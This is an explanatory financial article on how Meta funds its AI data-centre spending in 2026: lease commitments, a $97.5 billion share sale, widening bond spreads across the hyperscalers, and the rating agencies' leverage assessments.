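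Meta's shares rose more than 5% in late trading after the results came out, while investors focused on revenue and the new AI products. The next day they fell nearly 7%, and CNBC reported growing concern about Meta's creditworthiness, according to 中新经纬's *Meta人工智能支出导致自由现金流为负，股价暴跌近7%* (2026). *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) also described investors as increasingly wary of spending on data centres.

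Hours before the results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The penalty equals the total Meta raised in April, but the company plans to appeal and may end up paying much less.

### Contracts for another $825 billion

Meta could cut next year's planned capital expenditure if it had to, but it has much less freedom to cut what it has already signed for. At the end of March it had $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts. They covered data centres, space in other companies' data centres, and some network infrastructure, for terms of up to 30 years. Meta also had contracts it couldn't cancel for cloud computing, servers,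 energy and other things.

| End of | Leases not yet begun | Other contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $182.9bn | $237.7bn | $420.6bn |
| June 2026 | $279.0bn | $349.3bn | $628.3bn |
| September 2026 | $355.7bn | $454.5bn | $810.2bn |

Both columns nearly doubled in six months. Most of the third-quarter rise in leases came in July, when Meta signed about $68 billion of data centre leases that start in 2027 and 2028 and last 18 to 20 years, BTW Media reported. Meta must also buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, though it will owe less if the provider finds other customers. That brings the total to $825 billion, the figure in the headline of 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026). The total could still prove too low, because Meta counts only the minimum payment on contracts whose price can vary.

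The $825 billion should not be added to Meta's $83.66 billion of debt, because Meta has not yet received the buildings or services and will pay for them over many years as it uses them. Some of the contracts are for servers that will appear in capital expenditure when Meta buys them, so adding the commitments to the spending forecasts would count that money twice. The $355.7 billion of rent, if spread evenly over 20 years, would be about $18 billion a year, or 15% of Meta's 2025 operating cash flow.

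Meta can afford that while advertising grows, but lenders also have to consider the landlords' claims. Meta pays rent and interest from the same cash, and in a bankruptcy landlords would generally claim alongside the holders of its senior notes.

Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle together report about $1.3 trillion of leases that have not begun, according to *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026). Meta's share is more than a quarter.

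### The $97.5 billion share plan

Meta's managers had expected a shortfall for months. In May they showed the board three scenarios for the company's future. According to advisers' account in a proxy statement that Meta sent to shareholders on 21 October, the scenarios pointed to a need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, perhaps starting as early as that autumn. Meta had not committed to raising that much, and it gave no capital expenditure forecast for 2027 because it was still working on the budget.

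Meta had already cut about 8,000 jobs in May to save money, and in October it said it would move money from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual-reality business, to AI. Neither measure could cover a gap of hundreds of billions of dollars.

On 26 October Meta announced a plan to sell shares in three parts, for a total of about $95 billion. That night Meta (2026) announced the prices and increased the first part from $22.5 billion to $25 billion. This took the total to $97.5 billion, very little of which was due immediately. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026) called it Meta's largest ever sale of equity.

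The first part is a sale of 40 million ordinary shares at $625 each under forward sale agreements. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) describes how these work. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, or their affiliates, can borrow Meta shares from existing holders and supply them to the underwriters, who sell them to investors. Meta receives nothing at this stage. By 19 November 2027, it is due to issue 40 million new shares to the two banks and receive about $24.9 billion. The banks can then return the shares they borrowed.

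The agreements are binding and protect Meta from a fall in its share price. Meta could still sell at close to $625 if the price dropped to $400, but it would have sold too cheaply if the price rose to $900. Existing shareholders are diluted only when Meta issues the new shares, although the market price can react at once because investors have 40 million more shares to absorb.

The second part is $12.5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock. These shares normally pay a fixed dividend, ahead of any dividend on ordinary shares, and automatically convert into ordinary shares on a set date. Meta divided each preferred share into 20 depositary shares and sold 250 million depositary shares at $50 each. The underwriters had 30 days to buy up to 37.5 million more, which would bring in almost $1.9 billion. Unlike the forward sale, this sale pays Meta as soon as it closes.

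The dilution of other shareholders depends on the price of Meta's ordinary shares when the preferred shares convert. In a typical issue, a lower price gives holders of the preferred more ordinary shares, within fixed limits. If Meta based the upper limit on the $625 offer price, as is usual, the $12.5 billion of preferred shares would convert into at most 20 million ordinary shares.

The largest and least certain part is a possible sale of up to about $60 billion of Class C shares, a new class of listed shares without votes that Meta's board has approved and that takes effect in January 2027. Meta would use an at-the-market programme, in which brokers sell new shares a few at a time at that day's market price. EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026) noted that Meta had not agreed terms and did not expect to begin before the first quarter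 of 2027. Meta can sell less than $60 billion, or none. No bank has guaranteed a price, so if Meta's shares fell, it would have to issue more of them to raise the same amount.

Meta's third-quarter profit and its earnings per share imply that it has about 2.58 billion shares, which gives a rough measure of the dilution.

| Part | Money for Meta | New shares | Compared with existing shares |
|---|---|---|---|
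| Forward sale | $24.9bn by 19 November 2027 | 40 million | 1.5% |
| Preferred stock | $12.5bn at closing | up to about 20 million | 0.8% |
| Class C programme | up to $60bn from 2027 | about 97 million at $620 | 3.7% |

If Meta completed all three, each existing share's portion of future profits would shrink by a little under 6%. Zuckerberg controls Meta through a separate class of shares with ten votes each, and selling Class C shares would leave that control intact. Hoffman (2026) noted in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* that the company had created Class C only the week before.

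Investors ordered about five times as many ordinary shares as were on sale, and several times the preferred stock on offer, 杨 reported, citing Bloomberg. Over half of the ordinary shares went to long-term investors and existing shareholders, and the 15 largest buyers took about 70%. Investors can inflate orders for shares as easily as orders for bonds, so the price is a more reliable measure of demand. Meta sold the shares at 2.7% below the previous Friday's close, and by the end of Tuesday, 27 October, they had fallen to $620, so the new buyers were already losing money. 华尔街见闻 also reported that day that Nvidia, the chipmaker, planned to invest $3 billion in Meta and work more closely with it on Muse.

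Meta expected the forward sale to close on 29 October, when investors would receive shares but Meta would not yet receive cash. Meta can collect the $24.9 billion when it chooses to settle, up to the deadline in November 2027. Of the $97.5 billion, only the $12.5 billion of preferred stock was set to bring in cash within days, less than the $15 billion that the bond sale raised the following week.

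### Why sell shares before bonds?

The order of the sales favoured Meta's lenders. When Meta offered new bonds on 3 November, it had already arranged $37.5 billion of funding that would rank behind them, though most of the cash would come later. Meta's leverage at the end of June was about 0.8 times 2025 earnings, excluding leases. Borrowing the whole $97.5 billion instead would have raised it to nearly 1.8 times.

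Meta might need hundreds of billions of dollars, so it also had to keep lenders willing to lend again. In April they had already asked for wider spreads. Meta could have borrowed first and sold shares only when lenders balked, but by then its share price might have fallen too, and it would have had to sell more of the company to raise the same amount.

Selling shares at $625 was not obviously expensive, because it initially cost Meta about as much as borrowing at 6%. Excluding the settlement, Meta earned $7.40 a share in the third quarter, or $29.60 at an annual rate, so each $100 of shares sold gave the buyer a claim on about $4.70 of yearly profit. A 6% bond costs $6 a year on each $100, or about $4.70 after the federal tax deduction for interest. If Meta's profits double, the new shareholders' claim will double too, while bondholders will still get $6.

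That is a serious objection for any shareholder who believes in Zuckerberg's plans. If AI will make Meta much more profitable, existing shareholders are better off if the company borrows at a fixed rate than if it shares the gains with new investors. Shareholders who doubt the plans have less reason to mind sharing the risk, but they may well object to the spending itself. Otto wrote before the results that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for them.

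The sale also partly reverses years of buybacks, and Meta could have sold fewer shares if it had paid out less in 2025. Some of the benefit goes to investors who bought Meta's bonds in April. They put in no new money but now have a larger cushion against losses, at shareholders' expense.

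## Why lenders charged technology companies more during 2026

Other technology companies were also paying more to borrow. The other big spenders on AI are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and investors call all five companies hyperscalers because of the size of the data centres they run. From 2020 to 2024 the five together sold about $35 billion of US bonds a year, according to the fund manager Vanguard. They sold $67 billion in about a week around Meta's November sale, according to a note by the bank Goldman Sachs reported in 凤凰网's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026).

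### How much the companies borrowed

The five companies sold $93.3 billion of senior notes in the US in 2025 and $182.0 billion in 2026 up to 30 October, according to *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026). Four sales between September and November, listed by Quartz (2026), made up most of the 2025 borrowing.

| Company | Main sale of autumn 2025 | Dollar bonds in 2026 | Bonds in other currencies in 2026 |
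|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $15bn | $63bn | about $36bn |
| Alphabet | $17.5bn | $45bn | about $35bn |
| Meta | $30bn | $40bn | first euro sale in November |
| Microsoft | – | $25bn | – |
| Oracle | $18bn | $25bn | – |

Most of the 2026 amounts come from *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Brill manages investment-grade bonds at the fund company Invesco. The table also includes Microsoft's sale of 29 October and Meta's of 3 November, which are not on Brill's list.

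Companies that sell bonds in euros, sterling or yen reach investors who buy few dollar bonds. Aviva Investors (2026) found that such sales made up more than a third of the roughly $170 billion that hyperscalers had raised by late June. By Goldman's count, the five companies had raised $296 billion by the first week of November, equal to 36% of their capital expenditure for the year. KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* reported in September that Goldman forecast $420 billion for 2027, 60% more than in 2026, which implies that the bank then expected about $262 billion for all of 2026.

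Much larger totals also appear in the press, but they count different things.

| Total | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $182bn | 2026, to 30 October | Senior notes the five companies sold in the US |
| $296bn | 2026, to early November | The five companies' bonds, in dollars and other currencies |
| over $680bn | 2026, to October | Debt that any company sold to pay for advanced computing, except some private deals |
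| over $225bn | since the start of 2025 | Private investors' financing of data centres, without deals secured on chips |
| over $3tn | 2026 | Future rent, purchase contracts and guarantees of seven companies |

The $680 billion figure comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It includes public bonds and unregistered bonds sold to large institutions, but not other private placements, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Highly rated technology companies issued most of this debt, so it overlaps heavily with the $296 billion. Borrowing for advanced computing made up about 31% of investment-grade bond sales by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to 樊's *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (2026).

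The $3 trillion, also a Federal Reserve figure, is the most the seven companies could have to pay under their contracts, not money they have borrowed. It counts a dollar due in 2045 the same as a dollar due next year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the figure from company filings and found that most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, while only about 4% was guarantees for other companies.

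### How far spreads moved

The spread on the longest of Meta's November bonds was almost 90 basis points wider than in April. Prices for credit default swaps changed similarly. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly premium, quoted in basis points of the amount insured, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Most contracts last five years, so their prices are easier to compare than those of bonds with different maturities.

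Around May, insuring $10 million of Meta's debt cost $73,000 a year, or 73 basis points, according to the newsletter Briefs. InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026) reported that the premium had risen to 116 basis points by the end of October. Insuring Oracle's debt cost more, at about 275 basis points.

Spreads rose even for Microsoft, which has the top rating from both Moody's and S&P. Its bonds due in 2057 traded at 74 basis points over Treasuries in late October, about 15 more than at the start of the month. That was still well below the spread of 140 at which Microsoft first sold them in 2017.

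Swap premiums also give a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is. If sellers charged only for expected losses, the premium would equal the yearly chance of default times the share of the money lost. Traders usually assume a loss of 60%, so Meta's 116 basis points would imply a default chance of about 1.9% a year (1.16% / 0.6), or 9% over five years. Historically, well under 1% of companies with AA ratings have defaulted within five years. Few lenders think Meta's risk is that high, and portfolio managers told Reuters they were not worried about hyperscalers defaulting. Most of the premium must therefore compensate sellers for something else, such as the risk that the price of Meta's debt falls further.

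### Other companies' bonds

A general rise in corporate spreads explains little of this. The average spread on investment-grade bonds widened by just one basis point between mid-August and mid-October, according to a note by Goldman trader Jeffrey Papai. 鉅亨網's *高盛示警：AI債券發行空窗期即將結束！1500億美元融資潮恐衝擊信用債市* (2026) summarised the note.

Papai also recalculated the average spread without nine companies: the five hyperscalers and the chip and server makers Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Super Micro. Without them it was 2 to 2.5 basis points narrower. A year earlier, leaving them out had made it about 0.5 wider. These differences look tiny, but only because the nine are a small part of the market. If they make up a share w of it and have an average spread A, and all other companies have an average spread N, the overall average S is

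S = wA + (1 − w)N, so A − N = (S − N)/w

The nine made up a little over 6% of the market by value in October 2026, so they were paying roughly 33 to 42 basis points more than other companies. A year earlier, they made up just under 4% and were paying at least 12 basis points less than other companies. Their borrowing costs relative to other companies had therefore risen by about 50 basis points in a year. Figures Reuters reported in September show a similar gap, with about 115 basis points for AI-related companies, according to Goldman, and 78 for the whole investment-grade market, according to ICE BofA data.

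Lenders ask for wider spreads on longer loans, which explains part of the gap. According to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve*, 41% of the bonds the hyperscalers sold in 2025 and 2026 had maturities beyond 15 years, against 16% for US companies in general. But length can't explain much of the change, because Papai's figures imply that the nine companies' bonds had a duration roughly 30% longer than the market's in both years.

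The gap is more striking because most hyperscalers have better ratings than the average company. In May, insuring Meta's debt cost 73 basis points, while insuring an index of companies with an average rating of BBB+, four steps below Meta's, cost only 52. John Queen of the fund manager Capital Group said in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* that he had seen bonds rated AA or A trade at spreads normal for BBB or even BB. Lon Erickson of Thornburg, another fund manager, told Reuters that Meta's and Alphabet's bonds had consistently carried wider spreads than those of similarly rated companies.

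Spreads widened more generally around the end of October. Goldman's measure of the average investment-grade spread reached about 89 basis points on 4 November, just below its March high of 93. That may have added a little to what Meta paid. But the spread on Meta's longest bonds had risen since April by about as much as the entire average spread.

### More bonds than buyers wanted

Many fund managers blame the volume of new bonds. "Investors are only able to digest so much, so fast," Erickson said. When a company sells more bonds than its usual lenders want at the current spread, it has to pay more to attract others.

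New bonds usually yield slightly more than the same company's existing ones, and this extra yield, called the concession, measures how hard the new bonds are to sell. In early November it averaged about 18 basis points on AI-related bonds, compared with less than 7 on other bonds and an average of about 8 on AI-related bonds since the start of 2025. Investors had plenty of money for borrowers outside AI. In September the insurance broker Aon drew $65 billion of orders for a $13.5 billion sale and cut the spread on its 30-year bonds by 35 basis points during the day. A month earlier, Alphabet had needed a large concession to complete its sale.

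Papai found that spreads on AI debt widened at the start of each wave of sales and narrowed in quiet months such as May and September. This fits the supply explanation, but technology companies often sell bonds just after publishing their results. Meta announced higher spending the day before its bond sales in October 2025 and April 2026, so lenders were reacting to both the new bonds and the new spending plans.

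Expected bond sales can widen spreads too. Queen asked whether companies that hope to earn 30% or more on AI would care about paying another 50 or 100 basis points. If not, they will keep borrowing, and buyers who wait may get better terms. Brill wrote that Invesco was holding back some of its money for this reason. When enough large investors wait, companies selling bonds today have to offer wider spreads, which seems to confirm what those investors expected. Nick Elfner of the bond manager Breckinridge said that lenders can plan for a large borrowing programme if the company describes it in advance, but lose confidence when the company unexpectedly returns to borrow more after a few months.

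Many funds also limit how much they may lend to one borrower. Loren Moran of the fund manager Wellington told Reuters that some institutions were close to these limits once they counted debt from related data centre vehicles. For example, a $10 billion fund that may put 2% of its money into any one company can hold $200 million of Meta's debt. If it owns $150 million of Meta's bonds and $50 million of Hyperion's, and counts both as lending to Meta, it can't buy more at any spread. Meta then has to find other lenders, who can ask for a higher spread. Moran's account is plausible, but nobody has published how many funds have reached their limits.

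### Weaker cash flow and the events of late October

According to Goldman, the five companies together spent more on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. A company that runs short of cash is likely to borrow again, which adds to the supply of bonds.

Brill was fairly relaxed about this. The hyperscalers had added $365 billion of debt since the end of 2024, but their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation had grown by $323 billion, so they had added only about $1.13 of debt for each extra dollar of earnings. Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank also thought fears about credit quality might be overblown, because much of the debt came from companies with low leverage and rising earnings.

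This argument relies on earnings before depreciation, which leave out the cost of AI chips even though a company has to keep replacing them to maintain its earnings. Brill's article also disclosed that Invesco manages portfolios that may own the hyperscalers' bonds.

Several pieces of bad news arrived in the two weeks before Meta's sale. Meta reported negative free cash flow on 21 October. About a week later, Alphabet reported negative free cash flow for a second quarter in a row, and its shares had their worst day on record (Estrada, 2026: *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks of the AI spending*). OpenAI had reportedly cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. This mattered to lenders because AI developers are among the customers meant to pay for the new data centres. Disappointing results from Amazon and the chipmaker Intel then set off a wider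 fall in technology shares.

Microsoft sold its $25 billion of bonds on 29 October, amid this bad news. The next day their spreads widened by 2 or 3 basis points, which lowers the price of a 30-year bond by less than half a percent. The news therefore hurt Microsoft's new lenders far less than it hurt shareholders in the sector.

Oracle was a riskier borrower than the other companies. Its credit rating had already fallen to BBB-, one cut away from junk. The premium for insuring its debt had reached a record 261 basis points by mid-October, before the worst of the news from the other companies.

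### Doubt about AI revenue

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued in September that investors were worried about the companies themselves. Banks sell more bonds than any other industry, yet the cost of insuring their debt had stayed steady while the cost for hyperscalers rose. If volume alone pushed up spreads, he reasoned, banks' spreads should have risen too.

The comparison with bank debt is limited because investors have bought large amounts of it for decades and already have room for it in their portfolios. The hyperscalers doubled their borrowing within a year, and a sudden increase is harder for investors to absorb than a steady flow of the same size.

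Differences between the hyperscalers suggest that bond volume and limits on lending to single borrowers were not the main reason for wide spreads. Amazon had sold about $99 billion of bonds in 2026 and Alphabet about $80 billion, while Meta had sold $25 billion, yet Meta paid a much wider spread. It paid 220 basis points over Treasuries on a 30-year bond. Five days earlier, Microsoft's banks had first offered its 40-year bonds at 135 basis points, about the same as comparable bonds from Alphabet and Amazon.

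Negative free cash flow doesn't explain the difference either, because Alphabet's had lasted longer than Meta's. A more likely reason is that Meta, unlike Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, has no large cloud business to help it recover its spending. Colby Stilson of the investment firm Brown Advisory told Reuters that buyers needed strong conviction because of the coming supply and "the lack of visibility into that return on invested capital". That return is harder to predict for Meta than for a company that already has paying customers for its computing capacity. Meta's rating is also lower than Microsoft's, and its lenders had to account for very large future rent payments.

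The volume of bonds therefore explains much of the rise in spreads across the group, while doubts about particular companies explain why some spreads rose much more than others. These causes are hard to separate completely, because if AI revenue arrives late, the companies will have to sell more bonds, and lenders who expect that will ask for wider spreads now.

### How long the borrowing could last

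Bloomberg Intelligence, a research group, expects hyperscalers and newer companies that rent out AI computing to invest nearly $4.5 trillion over the next three years, 金融界 reported. If they borrowed 36% of that, the share hyperscalers borrowed in 2026, they would need about $1.6 trillion in debt. Goldman expects the five hyperscalers to sell $440 billion of bonds in 2027, and financing for individual projects to raise about $300 billion more. The bank thinks companies did some of their borrowing for 2027 in the autumn because they feared lenders might become less willing. It also expects AI-related debt to keep diverging from the rest of the market, according to 金融界's *高盛预计2027年全球信用债供应创新高 美国投资级发行2.4万亿美元* (2026).

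Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Borrowing could start to fall in 2028. This depends on operating cash flow continuing to grow while capital expenditure slows, and disappointing AI revenue would hold back that growth in cash flow.

Wider spreads will do little to slow the spending. An extra 37 basis points on $296 billion of bonds costs $1.1 billion a year, while the five companies' capital expenditure in 2026 is about $820 billion. Lenders would slow spending much more by refusing to buy some or all of the bonds the companies wanted to sell.

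Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, argues that limited capital and electricity, along with political constraints, could make the boom last longer. Investment booms usually end badly when companies build much more than their customers will pay for. If a company can't get enough money or electricity to build everything at once, demand has more time to catch up. Local politics could have the same effect. After the November elections, Goldman's economists thought temporary bans on construction might affect about 45% of planned US data centre capacity, though they expected any bans to be short.

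A slower boom would help lenders only if the limits on growth took effect before companies signed their contracts. Otherwise, a company such as Meta could owe rent on a finished building that is half empty because there isn't enough electricity.

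## What the rating agencies said before the sale

Late on Friday, 30 October, four days before the bond sale, S&P kept Meta's credit rating at AA- and changed its outlook from stable to negative. The agency was unsure how much Meta would spend and how long its cash flow would stay negative. A negative outlook does not mean S&P is considering an immediate cut, as IANS noted in *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). A one-step cut would take Meta to A+, which is well within investment grade and corresponds to the A1 rating Moody's gave Meta before its first bond sale in 2022.

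S&P had become "less certain that [Meta] will curtail its spending as previously anticipated", according to Tuoi Tre News' *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending* (2026). Meta had not yet published a capital expenditure forecast for 2027, so S&P had to make its own.

### The forecasts for 2026 to 2028

Ma (2026), in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*, reported S&P's forecasts for Meta's capital expenditure and free operating cash flow, S&P's version of free cash flow. Adding the two gives S&P's implied forecast for the cash Meta's operations will produce.

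| | 2025 (actual) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $72.2bn | $140bn | over $225bn | $252bn |
| Free operating cash flow | $43.6bn (Meta's definition) | −$22bn | −$71bn | −$39bn |
| Implied cash from operations | $115.8bn | about $118bn | about $154bn | about $213bn |

S&P expects capital expenditure to level off after 2028. Tuoi Tre News, which carried a Reuters story, gives the 2026 shortfall as $39 billion, but that is probably the figure for 2028. Meta's free cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was no worse than about minus $1.3 billion, so a $39 billion shortfall would require about minus $38 billion in the fourth quarter alone. Meta's own forecasts suggest minus $18 billion at worst. S&P's figure of $22 billion is also slightly outside that range, so S&P either defines cash flow more strictly or expects a worse quarter than Meta does.

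In August, S&P Global Ratings forecast in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) that free operating cash flow across the six largest hyperscalers, among which it counts SpaceX, would be negative in both 2026 and 2027. In October, it warned that Meta's cash flow could stay negative beyond 2028.

The forecasts are fairly optimistic about Meta's existing business, implying that cash from operations will grow by about 80% between 2026 and 2028. Insider Monkey's *Meta Platforms Inc. (META)* reported that Moody's expected revenue to grow 18% in 2027. If cash from operations also grew 18% a year, the shortfall would be about $86 billion in 2027 and $88 billion in 2028, raising the three-year total from $132 billion to about $196 billion.

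The shortfalls S&P forecasts for Meta in 2026 and 2027 total $93 billion, slightly less than the $97.5 billion that Meta could raise from its share plan. S&P expects Meta to cover the 2028 shortfall entirely with debt. Lenders in November 2026 therefore had reason to expect Meta to borrow tens of billions of dollars more, even if the share sales went well. Dividends and any buybacks would add to the amount Meta needs.

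### How a lease raises leverage

S&P's limit for an AA- rating is leverage of 1.0. S&P thinks Meta, whose leverage was about 0.1 in 2025, could exceed that limit as early as 2027. It attributes the increase mainly to data centre leases and less to bonds.

The 2025 figure is so low because S&P subtracts cash from debt. Meta ended the year with bonds and operating lease liabilities of about $84 billion, or 0.8 times its yearly earnings. Subtracting roughly $77 billion of cash equivalents and securities leaves about $7 billion, or a little under 0.1 times those earnings. S&P makes other adjustments too, but the basic calculation is:

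leverage = (bonds + lease liabilities − cash) / yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation and rent

The earnings figure is before rent because the debt figure already includes rent. Deducting it from earnings as well would count it twice.

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year on this measure and has $6 billion of bonds and $5 billion of cash. In 2026 it signs a 15-year lease, at $1 billion a year, on a data centre that opens in 2027. At a discount rate of 6%, the rent is worth $9.7 billion on the day the lease begins.

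| | Bonds minus cash | Lease liability | Yearly earnings | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: company signs the lease | $1bn | – | $10bn | 0.1 |
| 2027: lease begins | $1bn | $9.7bn | $10bn | 1.1 |
| Same, but the data centre adds $2bn to earnings | $1bn | $9.7bn | $12bn | 0.9 |
| Same as the second row, but the lease lasts only 4 years | $1bn | $3.5bn | $10bn | 0.4 |

The company's leverage rises tenfold on the day the building opens, even though it has sold no bonds. Its managers made the decision a year earlier, when leverage did not change. A rating agency therefore has to look at signed contracts to forecast leverage, and Meta has signed a great many.

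Meta had committed to $355.7 billion of rent on leases that had not yet begun. If spread evenly over 20 years and discounted at 6%, that rent would be worth about $204 billion, twice Meta's 2025 earnings on the same measure. Only some of these leases will start by the end of 2027. If half did, they would add about 1.0 to leverage at 2025 earnings, or about 0.7 if earnings had grown by 40% by then. When Meta crosses S&P's limit therefore depends partly on how quickly developers finish the buildings. The Hyperion leases won't affect the timing because they begin in 2029.

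S&P would not automatically lower the rating if leverage rose above the limit of 1.0. Rating agencies usually act when they expect a ratio to stay beyond a limit, and S&P is also watching whether cash flow recovers. It would have a good reason to wait if leverage rose because several data centres opened at once, then fell as they began to earn money. It would have much less reason to wait if leverage stayed above 1.0 and Meta were still spending more than it earned in 2029.

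### Can Meta earn enough from AI?

S&P also argued that Meta has fewer ways to make money from AI than its rivals because it does not rent out computing capacity as they do. S&P said Meta was relying instead on better advertising tools and new products such as Muse, and that it was "unclear when these revenue streams will generate material contributions" above their rising costs.

Asianet Newsable reported that analysts at the research firm Arete had made the same argument after Meta's January results. The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI spending became cloud revenue. Meta's became a cash-flow hole* (2026) also made it in July.

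Meta told Reuters that it "respectfully" disagreed and that it saw large product and business opportunities that supported its "very strong credit profile". It also said that AI was already producing stronger engagement and better returns for businesses, according to *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks* (Estrada, 2026). The two sides are closer on timing than this exchange suggests. Meta's managers had told investors in the spring that AI was already helping advertisers but that revenue from the investments would build up gradually over several years, according to a summary by Visible Alpha (2026), a research service owned by S&P Global but separate from its ratings business.

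Meta's results partly support both sides. Fortune (2026) reported that in the second quarter costs grew 55% and operating income fell 8%, although revenue rose 28%. In the third quarter, excluding the settlement with the states, revenue rose by $13.4 billion and costs by about $10.9 billion. Growth in advertising therefore more than covered the growth in accounting costs, but those costs did not yet include depreciation on most of the equipment Meta bought in 2026.

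If three-fifths of the $477 billion that S&P expects Meta to spend in 2027 and 2028 goes on equipment that lasts five years, that equipment will add roughly $57 billion a year to costs once installed. Meta would need that much more annual revenue to cover the added costs. Its revenue for 2026 will be about $256 billion, based on its results and its fourth-quarter forecast.

- If revenue grows 18% a year, it will be about $100 billion higher in 2028. That covers the depreciation and leaves $43 billion for rent, electricity, staff and profit growth.
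- If revenue grows 9% a year, it will be only about $48 billion higher, which does not even cover the depreciation.

Moody's expected the wider digital advertising market to grow about half as fast as Meta, so 9% is a reasonable guess for Meta's growth if it only keeps pace with other sellers of advertising. Meta has grown much faster than that in 2026, and its case is sound if it can continue for two more years. S&P is right that this is not yet certain, because Meta would have to keep taking market share or earn substantial revenue outside advertising.

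Semafor's *Meta plunges on AI spending scrutiny* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg suggested in July that Meta could raise revenue by renting out computing capacity, and that the company was promoting more paid services on its social networks. But he gave no details about renting out capacity, and S&P did not credit Meta with a cloud business in October. Meta also buys large amounts of cloud capacity from other companies. Until its own data centres open, renting out capacity would mostly mean giving up computing power it wants for itself.

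Lenders would still benefit from Meta's option to rent its servers to someone else. If Muse failed while demand for computing remained strong, Meta could recover some of the servers' cost that way. The option would be worth far less if demand for AI fell everywhere, which is the case lenders should worry about most.

S&P's comparison also leaves out that much of the rivals' AI revenue depends on a few developers, some of which need to keep raising money to pay their bills. OpenAI's latest fundraising was expected to value it at $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.4 trillion it had first sought, Ma reported, citing the *Financial Times*. The day before it changed Meta's outlook, S&P lowered its outlook on the chipmaker Broadcom because Broadcom depended increasingly on a few big customers. Meta's revenue comes from a much larger number of advertisers in many industries. But some AI developers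 have become financially stronger customers. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in late October showed that its cash flow had turned positive in the first half of 2026.

Nor does a cloud business guarantee positive cash flow. Microsoft's remained positive in the third quarter, but Alphabet's did not.

Bond prices suggest that lenders agree with S&P. Moody's rated Amazon A1 in February, one step below Meta, but Amazon's bonds traded at much narrower spreads than Meta's in the autumn.

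### Why Moody's was less worried

Moody's rates Meta Aa3, equivalent to AA-, and its outlook on the company was stable in February 2026. Insider Monkey reported that Moody's had reaffirmed its ratings after Meta's 2025 results, citing the company's leading position in digital advertising outside search, conservative finances, and substantial cash and other funds it can use quickly. Moody's expected Meta's revenue to grow by more than 20% in 2026.

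Moody's also saw pressure on cash flow, predicting little or no free cash flow for two years, but it considered the rest of Meta's finances strong enough to support the rating. Moody's made this forecast before most of the bad news. Meta later raised its capital expenditure forecast three times, and its leases that had not yet begun nearly doubled between March and September. S&P's forecasts took all of this into account.

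The agencies also treat cash differently: S&P subtracts it from debt when calculating leverage, while Moody's usually does not and considers it separately, as part of liquidity. If Meta sold $25 billion of bonds and held the cash, Moody's leverage figure would rise immediately by about 0.25 times 2025 earnings. S&P's figure would rise only when Meta spent the money, for example on servers. The difference affects Meta because it has borrowed early and spent later.

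A company can have more cash than bonds and still exceed S&P's limit. A company with $100 billion of cash, $80 billion of bonds, $150 billion of lease liabilities and yearly earnings of $120 billion could repay every bond tomorrow, which is reassuring about the next year or two. But its leverage after subtracting cash is about 1.1, because it has also committed to paying rent for many years. At the end of March, Meta's cash and securities exceeded its long-term debt by more than $22 billion. The April bond sale increased its cash and debt equally, and spending has since reduced the cash.

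*Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026) counted $662 billion of leases that Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had signed but that had not begun at the last count. This was 113% of the companies' combined debt as Moody's measures it, although the comparison overstates how much the leases would add to debt because the rent is undiscounted. The total had roughly doubled by the autumn. Moody's, like S&P, adds leases to debt when they begin. It also warned that a company cannot sell or pledge a data centre it only rents.

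Moody's was particularly concerned about short leases with guarantees, such as Meta's at Hyperion. Data centre leases in the US used to run 10 to 15 years, but many new ones are much shorter, because the equipment lasts only four to six years and the tenant wants to decide later whether to replace it. Under accounting rules, a renewal must be "reasonably certain" to count, which Moody's takes to mean a chance of more than 70%.

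Moody's said it might add its own estimate to a company's debt when the company will have to pay either rent or a guarantee but records neither. Suppose a tenant has a 60% chance of renewing its lease and paying rent worth $8 billion, and a 40% chance of leaving and paying $3 billion under the guarantee. The probability-weighted average is $6 billion, but the tenant records nothing because renewal is not certain enough and leaving is not likely enough.

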